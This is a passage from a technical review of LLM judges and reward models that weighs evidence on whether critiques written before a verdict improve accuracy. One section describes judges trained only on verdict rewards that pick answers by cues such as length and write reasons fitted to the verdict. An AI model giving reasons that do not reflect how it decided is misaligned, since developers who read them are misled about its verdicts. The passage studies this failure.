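A teacher can also influence what the judge pays attention to. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained without a teacher favored the answer with the longer, tidier list. The judge trained with a teacher gave accuracy the most weight and correctly chose the other answer. One of its objections was that vision loss is not typical of the disease, which is questionable because the disease can damage the retina. A reward based only on the verdict reinforces a mistake like this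 along with the rest of the critique.

Hong's results separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of reinforcement learning. All the judges started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the same 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences. The teacher, an open reasoning model called QwQ-32B, wrote ten long critiques of each pair, and one judge learned to imitate the longest critique that reached the right verdict. This judge scored 75.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 68.3% for a scalar-head model and 67.8% for a judge that imitated short critiques written by people.

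Reinforcement learning then left accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged at 75.1% but shortened the critiques from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800. On held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 81.5%. The judge with short human critiques scored 81.0% there, so on familiar data the long critiques and reinforcement learning together added only 0.5 points over simple imitation. Hong did not train a verdict-only judge, so the judge with the 7-point lead on RM-Bench has no baseline with both the same output layer and the same training method.

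### Different methods for judges that all write critiques

*J1* isolates the training method more cleanly. It used reinforcement learning to train its judges on 22,000 artificial preference pairs, 17,000 from chat and 5,000 from mathematics. For the chat pairs, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the user's request. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs with two rounds of direct preference optimization. Both judges write critiques, so the presence of written reasoning can't explain the difference between them.

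On Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark of human preferences and objectively checkable answers, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from EvalPlanner's 54.1% to 59.8% with 8 billion parameters and from 67.9% to 69.6% with 70 billion. The smaller EvalPlanner judge had scored below the original Llama model, which reached 55.5%. EvalPlanner's prompt asks for a plan before the evaluation, but this explains little of the difference. When *J1* trained its small judge with a similar prompt, accuracy fell by only about a point on human preferences and by less on checkable answers.

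The exact reward mattered too. A pairwise judge can earn rewards while still favoring whichever answer comes first. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders raised the share of JudgeBench pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%.

*J1* includes neither a verdict-only judge nor a scalar-head model trained on the same pairs. It lists PPE scores for two 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, each trained on 237,000 preference pairs. The scalar-head model scored 67.5%, while the critique-writing model scored 62.2%, or 65.2% with 32 votes. The critique-writing model scored lower even though it had also gone through reinforcement learning, so neither critiques nor reinforcement learning guarantees an advantage over a well-trained scalar head.

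### Training critiques with the Bradley-Terry model

Rewarding a judge only for whether its verdict is right suits mathematics better than human preferences, where the rejected answer may also be good. Suppose a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 and gets a reward of 1 if the answer people preferred scores higher. The reward is the same for scores of 7.1 and 7.0 as for 9 and 2, so it doesn't teach the judge how strong the preference is.

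Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, replace this reward with a likelihood. Their judge writes a critique of one answer, and the developer then reads off the probability of Yes to a question such as "Is this response good?". Averaging over possible critiques gives the answer's strength in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$s(y)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,c)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{s(y^{+})}{s(y^{+})+s(y^{-})}.$$

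The critique is a hidden variable here, since the data records which answer a person chose but not the reasoning behind the choice. The averages sit inside a logarithm, which makes the loss harder to optimize than an average reward. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-w\,\big[\nabla\log s(y^{+})-\nabla\log s(y^{-})\big],\qquad w=\frac{s(y^{-})}{s(y^{+})+s(y^{-})}.$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong preference. It corresponds to $1-p$ in label training, so pairs that the judge gets badly wrong have the most influence.

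Feng and colleagues estimate both strengths from four sampled critiques per answer. Suppose the critiques of the chosen answer lead to Yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and those of the rejected answer to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35, so the loss is 0.43 and $w$ is 0.35. Each critique then counts in proportion to its Yes probability, so the first critique of the chosen answer gets 35% of the weight and the last gets 8%. Training makes favorable critiques more likely for the chosen answer and less likely for the rejected one.

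The judges were trained from four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 to 20,000 pairs per task. The table shows accuracies averaged over the four models. No judge used voting.

| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scalar-head model, Bradley-Terry loss** | 67.9% | 59.5% | 79.6% |
| **Verdict-only judge, pairwise** | 68.0% | 51.0% | 75.2% |
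| **Pairwise critiques, GRPO** | 63.6% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| **Pointwise critiques, GRPO** | 57.2% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| **Pointwise critiques, Bradley-Terry likelihood** | 70.4% | 61.4% | 84.7% |

The new method beat the scalar-head model in all twelve comparisons, by 1.9 to 5.1 points on average per task. It beat the GRPO judges by far more, but part of that lead probably comes from formatting. The GRPO judges had no warm-up training and had to print their verdicts in a set format, whereas the new method reads the Yes probability directly. Feng and colleagues also raised any accuracy below 50% to 50%, which hides how badly some GRPO judges failed.

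A test of the finished 7-billion-parameter judge from Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The judge scores 85.2% on RewardBench but only 55.0%, near chance, on Feng and colleagues' school mathematics pairs. A judge with that RewardBench score is unlikely to do so badly on school mathematics unless something in the test setup, such as the format or a length limit, interferes.

In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the base models, the weight $w$ in the new training method mattered more than whether the model had a critique. Giving a scalar-head model critiques from the untrained Llama changed its accuracy by between −0.1 and 0.9 points. With critiques trained by the new method, the judge scored 1.3 to 4.4 points above the plain scalar-head model. Removing $w$ from that method lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2.9 on following instructions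 and 19.5 on mathematics.

Feng and colleagues did not use the same likelihood to train a judge that gives its Yes probability without a critique. Their method differs from the scalar-head model in its output layer and prompt as well as its critique. A verdict token has no consistent advantage over a scalar head, so the critique is still the most likely source of the remaining gain.

### How much of the gain belongs to the method

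Only Xiong and colleagues gave a verdict-only judge the same reinforcement learning as a judge that writes critiques, so only their results directly separate the effect of written reasoning from that of training. On a task where written checking should help most, matching the training removed half of the apparent benefit of reasoning for the larger model and nearly all of it for the smaller one.

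The split for chat and mixed tasks is less certain. Chen and colleagues' lead of 3.8 points shrinks to 2.6 when both judges learn by imitation, which suggests that reinforcement learning and the additional data account for about a third of it. Some of the remaining 2.6 points comes from the teachers. Feng and colleagues' judges gained 2 to 5 points without a teacher, compared with a scalar-head model trained on the same pairs with a closely related loss. Critiques are therefore probably worth a few points on these tasks when the training is comparable. Changing only the training method can matter as much, as it did for the smaller *J1* judge, which scored 5.7 points higher than EvalPlanner.

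## Do the gains come from what the critique says or from extra computation?

Most of the evidence suggests that the gains come from what the critique says. Judges that use extra computation for repeated verdicts or for examples in the prompt improve far less than judges that reason in writing. But nobody appears to have run two of the most direct tests on a judge: replacing its critique with meaningless tokens, and editing the critique before the verdict. Reinforcement learning can also improve a judge's verdicts while making its stated reasons worse, so the useful content isn't always in those reasons.

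### Two explanations and four controls

On Tim's cable problem, the critique put the correct bundle price, 16 dollars, into the judge's input before the verdict. The judge may have done better because it could use this result, or because any text of that length would have helped. A transformer computes a new set of hidden states for every token, so a judge that writes 200 tokens has more computation to use in its verdict, whatever the words are.

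The two explanations overlap because one kind of extra computation, a longer chain of steps, requires meaningful text. Every token passes through the same fixed number of layers, so a meaningless token adds calculations alongside the existing ones without allowing a longer chain. A written result allows one because the network takes the result in again at the first layer and can build on it. For example, once "20 dollars" is in the text, the next pass can start from it and subtract the discount.

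Four controls help to separate the explanations:

| Control | Result if content matters | Result if computation is enough | Tried on judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal computation, spent another way** | The critique keeps its lead | The lead disappears | Yes |
| **Filler tokens in place of the critique** | Accuracy falls to the verdict-only level | Accuracy stays the same | Apparently not |
| **Altered critique of the same length** | The verdict changes with the text | The verdict stays the same | Only with critiques by other models |
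| **Critique after the verdict** | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Yes |

The last control puts the critique after the verdict, where it cannot affect the verdict. This removes the effects of both the critique's content and the extra computation, so the control can show whether writing the critique first helps, but not which of the two is responsible.

The filler test comes from research on question answering. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had written. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that dots can match written reasoning on certain tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that filler raised some frontier models' accuracy on synthetic tasks by up to 13 points. Filler might also help a judge.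 If a judge scored 75% with no critique, 80% with a critique and 76% with dots of the same length, computation alone would account for 1 of the 5 points gained.

Ye and colleagues ran something close to the altered-critique test by giving a scalar-head model critiques from different models. Command R was much less accurate on reasoning questions with critiques from a weak model than with critiques from GPT-4-Turbo. It read a critique before scoring in both cases, so differences in content probably explain most of the gap. To run the test on a judge's own critique, one could change one line about Tim's bundle from 16 dollars to 8, leave the rest alone and check whether the verdict flips.

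When a judge reasons first, its text usually settles the verdict before the verdict token. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), an attempt to detect a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities of its verdict words failed because the judge had "already committed in prose". But a judge could also favor an answer from the start and write a critique to match. The critique would then convey the verdict without making it more accurate.

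How much a judge can work out before it writes anything seems to depend on the task. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compares the stated verdicts of 50 judges with probes, small classifiers trained on a judge's internal activations. On RewardBench 2, the stated verdicts were right 62% of the time and the probes 84% to 91%, so the judges' activations contained information that their verdicts did not reflect. On JudgeBench, the verdicts were right 52% of the time and the probes only 54% to 55%. The activations held little extra information there, so a judge has to work out the answer before giving a verdict, and written reasoning should help.

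### Computation without long reasoning

Jayarao and colleagues counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs) a judge uses for each comparison. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, with reasoning mode on and off. They also tried to improve the non-reasoning judges with labeled examples in the prompt, a rubric for each type of question, a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or repeated samples combined into one verdict.

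The three models averaged 51.9%, 67.6% and 79.1% over RewardBench's four categories with reasoning off and no help. The table shows how many points each change added and how much computation the largest model used relative to this baseline.

| Change | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Computation, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mode** | +10.1 | +10.3 | +10.5 | 1.8× |
| **Seven examples** | +4.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 | 8.2× |
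| **Reference answer** | −1.3 | +3.3 | +6.2 | 1.4× |
| **Rubric** | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.9 | 1.3× |
| **Repeated samples** | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 3.0× |

For the largest model, repeated sampling used more computation than reasoning mode but brought less than a tenth of the gain. Adding seven examples to the prompt used more than four times as much computation as reasoning but brought less than half the gain. Extra computation therefore isn't enough by itself. But these comparisons don't replace a filler test, because only the reasoning judge could build on a long series of intermediate results. A longer prompt only adds calculations alongside the existing ones, and each repeated sample starts again from the beginning.

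The benefit of reasoning varied widely by category. It added 19.0 points to the largest model's accuracy on reasoning questions and 18.7 on difficult chat, but 1.0 on ordinary chat, where the model already scored 95%. Safety was the only category in which the rubric helped this model more than reasoning did, and the rubric used less computation. It defined a good refusal and listed common failures. A judge can't deduce a developer's safety policy by thinking longer, so this information mattered more than extra computation there.

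With reasoning on, the smallest model used 4.3 times its usual computation on reasoning questions and gained 18.8 points. But on difficult chat and safety questions it still stayed below 50%, because it was too weak to benefit from the additional tokens.

FLOPs understate the delay that reasoning causes. A network can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write a critique one token at a time. A model given seven examples in its prompt may therefore return a verdict sooner than one that writes a critique, despite using more arithmetic.

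### A prompted judge's gains on JudgeBench

Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, measured what several rounds of writing add when the model doesn't change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged JudgeBench's 350 pairs. The baseline prompt asked only for A or B. A longer prompt, the scaffold, told the model to study the material, explain the topic to someone unfamiliar with it, find the gaps in its explanation and then simplify. Morandi next drew ten samples with this prompt and took a majority vote. Finally, the model wrote a critique of all ten samples before giving one verdict.

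| Procedure | Accuracy | Added | Output tokens per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Letter only** | 64.6% | | 5 |
| **Scaffold, one sample** | 74.0% | 9.4 | about 480 |
| **Scaffold, ten votes** | 77.7% | 3.7 | about 4,800 |
| **Scaffold, ten samples and a final critique** | 78.6% | 0.9 | about 5,500 |

Two thirds of the 14-point rise came from the first 480 tokens. Using ten times as many tokens added another 3.7 points, similar to the gains from voting that Mahan and colleagues measured. If the gains came from the amount of computation, a tenfold increase should have added more. But independent samples can't build on one another, so voting tests the effect of repetition rather than of longer reasoning.

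In one of Morandi's examples, ten samples from the same model and prompt all had the chance to write before answering, and their verdicts depended on what they wrote. The question was when a court may admit evidence of a person's character in a lawsuit for malicious prosecution. When the judge could give only a letter, it chose the wrong answer. With the scaffold, seven of the ten samples worked through the rule, identified character as itself an issue in such a lawsuit, and chose correctly. The other three followed a cleverly worded distractor to the wrong answer.

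Morandi estimates that about 3 of the scaffold's 9.4 points came from its fixed answer format rather than from reasoning, because a reply without a readable A or B counted as wrong. The special teaching instructions may also matter little. They scored 3 to 7 points higher than other prompts, including a plain instruction to think step by step, but the test had only 50 pairs, so the difference was two to four pairs. Telling the model to criticize itself within the same reply gave 70.4%, lower than the scaffold alone.

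The evidence for the final critique is weaker still. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, which is three pairs out of 350. Morandi also reports that the critique and the vote disagreed on 24 pairs and that the critique was right on 18 of them. That would be a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, which doesn't match the measured accuracies. The reported token ratios are also inconsistent. Morandi says the scaffold uses about 4 times as many output tokens as the baseline and the full procedure 47 times as many, but the token counts imply about 100 times and more than 1,000 times.

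### Verifiers with equal budgets

A developer can also use the computation for a critique to generate more candidate answers. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter scalar verifier scored them in one pass, and Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier, wrote long critiques of them.

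Generating 32 solutions to a problem took about $2.0\times10^{16}$ FLOPs. Scoring them with the scalar verifier added 2%, while one critique of each added more than 150%. The scalar verifier was weak when used alone. Choosing its top-ranked solution gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for simply taking the most common final answer. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the two. They grouped the $N$ solutions by final answer and chose the answer $a$ with the highest value of

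$$\bar r_a-\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average verifier score of the solutions that reach $a$, $n_a$ is the number of those solutions, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for rare answers. This raised accuracy to 69.1%. Heimdall's scores went through the same kind of rule.

The scalar method beat the generative one by 6.1 points with a total budget of $5\times10^{15}$ FLOPs and by 2.5 points with twice that budget. With two critiques per solution, its best configuration, the generative method moved ahead only above about $2.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, or about 22.5 minutes per problem on a single graphics processor. No verifier can choose a correct solution that the first model never produced, so a small budget is better used to generate more solutions, and critiques become worthwhile once additional solutions stop helping.

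These results compare accuracy relative to the computation used and don't identify what makes a critique useful. The generative verifier's eventual lead could come from what its critiques say, its larger size or its training. Size also explains much of the difference in computation. A scalar verifier as large as Heimdall would need about 20 times as much computation as the small one, but that is still only about a quarter of what one round of critiques needs. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a lead of 6.1 points is about two problems. The study's narrow error margins come from redrawing solutions to the same problems, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few problems.

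### Critiques written after the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared three output formats for prompted judges: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict only. The questions covered medicine and science, and each had a rubric of weighted criteria. The judge marked each criterion true or false, and the answer's reward was the weighted share marked true.

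The researchers used these rewards to train policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters with GRPO, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They tested every policy on two of four question sets per subject area, which gave 16 combinations of policy, judge and test set. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers. The verdict-first format produced the best policy in 12 of the 16 combinations, and the other two formats did so in 3 each, counting each of the two ties for both tied formats.

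Averages show that the advantage was confined to the smaller judge:

| Judge's output | Average policy score, 3-billion judge | Average policy score, 20-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Critique, then verdict** | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| **Verdict only** | 34.9% | 35.0% |
| **Verdict, then critique** | 35.9% | 35.3% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge, which then gives a verdict consistent with the mistake. Giving the verdict first avoids this. The explanation fits the smaller judge's results, but it can't account for all of the 1.8-point difference. The verdict-only judge trailed the verdict-first judge by 1.0 point, even though neither had written any reasoning before its verdict. That gap must come from the prompt or from chance, and so could part of the remaining 0.8 points.

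The verdict-only prompt called for an empty explanation field, whereas the verdict-first prompt asked for a brief justification. Asking for a justification may change the verdict, even when the verdict is written first. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model. If it generated reasoning before its formatted reply, the verdict followed some reasoning in all three formats, and the order of the fields would matter little.

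The verdict-first format had a less consistent advantage in accuracy than in policy training. The researchers used the majority verdict of three stronger models as reference labels, and the verdict-first judge agreed with these labels most often in five of eight settings. It accepted more criteria that the answer met than the critique-first judge did, but also more that the answer did not meet, so its advantage came partly from being more lenient.

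In seven of eight settings, an auditing model found that critiques supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. This isn't evidence of better reasoning, because a critique written after the verdict can be made to fit it, and a pure rationalization would score well. The verdict-only judge repeated its own verdicts most reliably, as expected, since it has no sampled critique to vary them. When the instructions became stricter or more permissive, the verdict-first judge was the most stable in seven of eight settings.

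Another result suggests that some of the smaller judge's critiques added noise. GRPO learns only when answers to the same question receive different rewards. In all four combinations of policy and subject, the smaller judge produced the fewest tied rewards when it wrote critiques first, which should have helped training. But the policies trained on those rewards were the worst on average, so some of the differences in reward probably didn't reflect differences in quality.

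The pattern did not clearly hold at a larger size. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, the verdict-first format beat the critique-first format on three of four test sets, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. On the fourth it was 3.5 points worse, which left it half a point behind on average.

Judges rarely reverse a verdict after stating it. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that judges opened with one letter and settled on the other after reasoning on at most 5.5% of pairs. It also compares the accuracy of the verdict implied by the first token's probabilities with that of the verdict reached after writing. The two differed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions.

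Writing a reply first affected position bias much more than accuracy. Three Qwen3 judges did not start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When Villuri and colleagues forced a verdict from the first token on such pairs, 90% of the verdicts flipped after the answers swapped places. After the judges had written their replies, 48% flipped, about as many as with random guessing. Writing therefore removed a strong preference for the first answer on these difficult pairs, but did not make the verdicts more consistent than guesses. This would explain why accuracy hardly changed, because always choosing the first answer and guessing are both right about half the time when the order is random.

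### Verdicts that follow misleading labels

A written critique can also protect a verdict from irrelevant cues if the judge bases the verdict on it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the judges compared two summaries with equivalent content, both written by the same language model. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers first showed the labels the wrong way round and then corrected them. A sound verdict should not have changed, because the summaries stayed the same.

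Judges that gave a verdict with a short explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Another group wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could not revise. These judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts. The fixed notes partly guarantee this result, because a label revealed later can't alter them. The study measures stability, not accuracy, since neither of two equivalent summaries is the right choice.

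Telling a judge to consider the criteria didn't help in the same way. Compared with plain judges, judges given that instruction changed their verdicts just as often, and their verdicts shifted further toward a summary when the researchers padded it with redundant text. But the printed prompt requires the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may have chosen a verdict before writing anything about the criteria. In that case, the instruction added no content for the verdict to use.

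In reasoning mode, the model does write its text before giving a verdict, and Jayarao and colleagues found that this mode made verdicts more resistant to such cues. When they told Qwen3-4B that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, its consistency was 86.6% with reasoning off and 91.8% with it on. When they lengthened the wrong answer, turning reasoning on raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%.

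### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

If the content of a critique matters, training a judge to write better reasons should improve its verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested this by comparing the judge's reasons with those of human experts. They took experts' explanations of their preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset and had GPT-5 split each one into separate points backed by evidence. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to these points.

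Each match gets a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and each reason can count only once, so a single vague reason can't earn credit for several points. For an example with a set $H$ of human points, the judge's rationale consistency is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij},$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching between human points and the judge's reasons. The overall figure is the average over all examples.

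In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the answer that the expert preferred, so they score the same on static accuracy. The expert had made four points, including that the losing answer exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3 made three of these points. o3-mini made none, and instead praised the winning answer for its emojis and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

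Rationale consistency measures whether a judge's reasons agree with people's, not whether those reasons caused its verdict. A judge may find a valid flaw that the expert missed, or list good reasons that played no part in its choice. The limit on reasons also lowers some scores, since a judge allowed five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, or 71%.

In training, Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual verdict reward of 1 or 0 by a reward for the judge's reasons, so a wrong verdict earned nothing. The reward for reasons was average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match human points come early in the list. If a judge matches two of four human points, this reward is $(1/1+2/3)/4=0.42$ when the matches are its first and third reasons, and $(1/1+2/2)/4=0.50$ when they are its first and second.

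They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on this combined reward and on the verdict alone, and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

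Both versions of each model wrote critiques and learned through the same algorithm, so neither the presence of a critique nor reinforcement learning explains the gains. This is some of the best evidence that the content of the critiques matters, though they may also have differed in length. The larger judge's reward also produced a better policy, which scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of user requests, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only version.

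Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. A good critique therefore doesn't automatically produce a good verdict, and the judge has to learn to use the critique.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea without human reasons in the reward. Its judge, STEP-GRM, writes a list of criteria for each pair of answers, decides which answer is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate model also judges each criterion, seeing only the two answers and that criterion, so it can't adjust its decision to fit the overall verdict. Training rewards STEP-GRM for agreeing with this model on each criterion, in addition to the usual reward for the overall verdict. STEP-GRM also learns from reference criteria written by a much larger model.

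The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 77.6% on RewardBench and RM-Bench after imitating the larger model's evaluations. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the verdict alone raised this to 78.3%, and the full method reached 79.7%. The average was 78.6% without the reward for individual criteria and 78.9% without the reference criteria. The differences are small, but both the reward for individual criteria and the reference criteria seem to help.

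### Better verdicts with worse reasons

When training rewarded only the verdict, the judges in both studies became more accurate, but their reasons got worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured this on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3. They took reference criteria and judgments from human feedback, then checked how closely the judge's criteria matched the reference criteria and how often its judgments on matching criteria were correct.

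| Training | Correct overall verdicts | Match with human criteria | Correct decisions on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation only** | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| **Then verdict reward** | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| **Then full STEP-GRM method** | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

The verdict reward added 2.2 points to overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on individual criteria by 4.3 points. The overall gain therefore can't have come from better decisions on those criteria. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of training reduced rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that only praised one answer, without comparing it to the other, rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 37.2% and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

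Reinforcement learning on verdicts gives every token in a critique the same credit, so it can reward a critique that doesn't give the real reason for the verdict. If the longer answer is usually better in the training data, a judge can pick it for its length, claim that it is also clearer and more accurate, and earn the full reward whenever the verdict is right. Checks such as counting the characters in an advertisement take more text and can go wrong, so training may replace them with simpler cues that work equally well on the training pairs.

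The critique may still be useful in such a judge. Xiong and colleagues' larger judge scored much higher with critiques than without them, under the same reinforcement learning on verdicts. The text could help in ways that a comparison with human reasons doesn't capture, for instance by restating the relevant parts of two long answers. It could also provide extra computation regardless of its meaning, which only a filler test would reveal. But higher accuracy is not evidence that the listed reasons produced the verdict, and a developer who reads them to learn why an answer lost may be reading a justification written to fit the verdict.

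Weak reasons may also matter more on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues' two versions earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts during training, yet they differed by 6 to 9 points on JudgeBench. Cues that work on the training pairs can fail when the better answer is not the longer or tidier one. However, the judges with the combined reward also had the advantage of learning from expert explanations that the other judges never received. To separate the effect of these explanations from that of rewarding good reasons, a developer could first have both judges imitate the explanations and then reward only one of them for its reasons.

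## On which tasks does reasoning before scoring lower accuracy?

Reasoning before scoring has lowered accuracy in predicting which story readers will like, grading answers one at a time on a fine scale, ranking search results, and detecting harmful text when very few false alarms are allowed. Judges that give a separate verdict on every step of a long solution have also done badly. Some of these losses come from how the judge learned to reason or how the developer reads its score. In strong judges, long reasoning mostly stops improving accuracy, and the few losses are small enough to be due to chance.

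### Predicting readers' taste

The clearest case is *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of short stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories written to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Each pair contains two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The winner had to lead by at least 25% and to have been posted later, so extra time on the forum couldn't explain its lead. Fein and colleagues also balanced the stories' lengths, because longer stories had won 65% of the pairs. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 newer ones.

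Of the three kinds of reward model trained on these pairs, the best scalar-head model was right on 78% of the test pairs, and the best verdict-only judge did almost as well. The critique-then-verdict judge scored 72%. On a test set of this size, a 6-point gap is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The gap narrowed as model size increased. Verdict-only judges with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, while critique-then-verdict judges started lower and improved steadily with size to 74%.

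Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds "textual noise" when judging a narrative. They read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke. In one, a tyrannical queen wins over her opponents through absurd politeness. A critique can discuss imagery and structure at length without addressing whether such a joke works. Fein and colleagues also examined which features of written explanations went with correct verdicts, using judges not trained on the stories. Explanations that discussed the plot were right more often, by 14.8%, but most other features made little difference.

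### The teacher's share of the loss

The critiques may have lowered accuracy because they were written by GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with readers on only 70.2% of the test pairs. The judge that learned to imitate these critiques did slightly better than GPT-4.1, but not as well as judges that learned directly from readers' votes.

Rationale distillation is a weak way to teach taste, whether or not GPT-4.1 knew which story had won when it wrote the critiques. If it didn't know, roughly three in ten critiques would have argued for the wrong story. Discarding those would remove the pairs on which readers' taste differs from GPT-4.1's, which are the most informative pairs. If it did know, it was justifying a given verdict, and the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained on such justifications generalized poorly.

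Reinforcement learning on the judge's own critiques avoids this problem. Raychev and colleagues later trained judges this way on LitBench stories, and those judges did better with reasoning than without it. This is strong evidence that distillation caused much of the original loss of accuracy. Judges that reason also do better on WritingPreferenceBench, another test of creative writing, but a ranking of finished models is weaker evidence because the models usually differ in training data as well as in whether they reason.

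The number of critiques also affects accuracy. Fein and colleagues took one critique per pair and always used the most probable next token. Majority voting added 1.5 to 4.8 points in Mahan and colleagues' experiments, so it might have closed most of the gap for the largest LitBench judges. The scalar-head model, which reached 78% in a single pass, would still have needed far less compute.

Results from untrained judges suggest that reasoning helps less when judging stories than when judging mathematics. On LitBench, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 71.0%, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not, scored 70.0%, a difference of about one standard error. Both models wrote an explanation before the verdict, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning.

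### Grading on a fine scale

A judge that reasons before scoring tends to settle on one score, which can hide small differences between answers. Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first. It gives the first answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the second an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8. The average scores are 7.4 and 7.2, so the first answer ranks higher. If the developer takes only the most probable score, both answers tie at 7.

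If the judge first writes a critique of each answer, and each critique gives its answer a 7, the probability of a 7 may be 99% for both. Averaging then no longer helps, because the critiques have removed the slight preference from the probabilities.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how reasoning narrows the score distributions of prompted judges on RewardBench. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of its score distribution was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 0.8 and 0.5.

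They then compared accuracy with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The table gives their RewardBench results when the judge's probabilities, rather than its single most probable verdict, decide the winner. Prometheus 2 is an open model built for judging.

| Judge | Grading each answer, with reasoning | Grading each answer, without | Choosing the better of two, with reasoning | Choosing the better of two, without |
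|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| **Prometheus-2-7B** | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Reasoning made every judge less accurate when the judges graded answers separately, by 6.6 to 10.6 points for the three small models. The same models gained 4.8 to 20.9 points from reasoning when they chose between two answers. A choice between A and B has no intermediate grades for reasoning to remove, and comparing two long texts in a single pass is hard for a small model. The difference in format also helps explain why Jayarao and colleagues found gains, since their judges saw both answers together.

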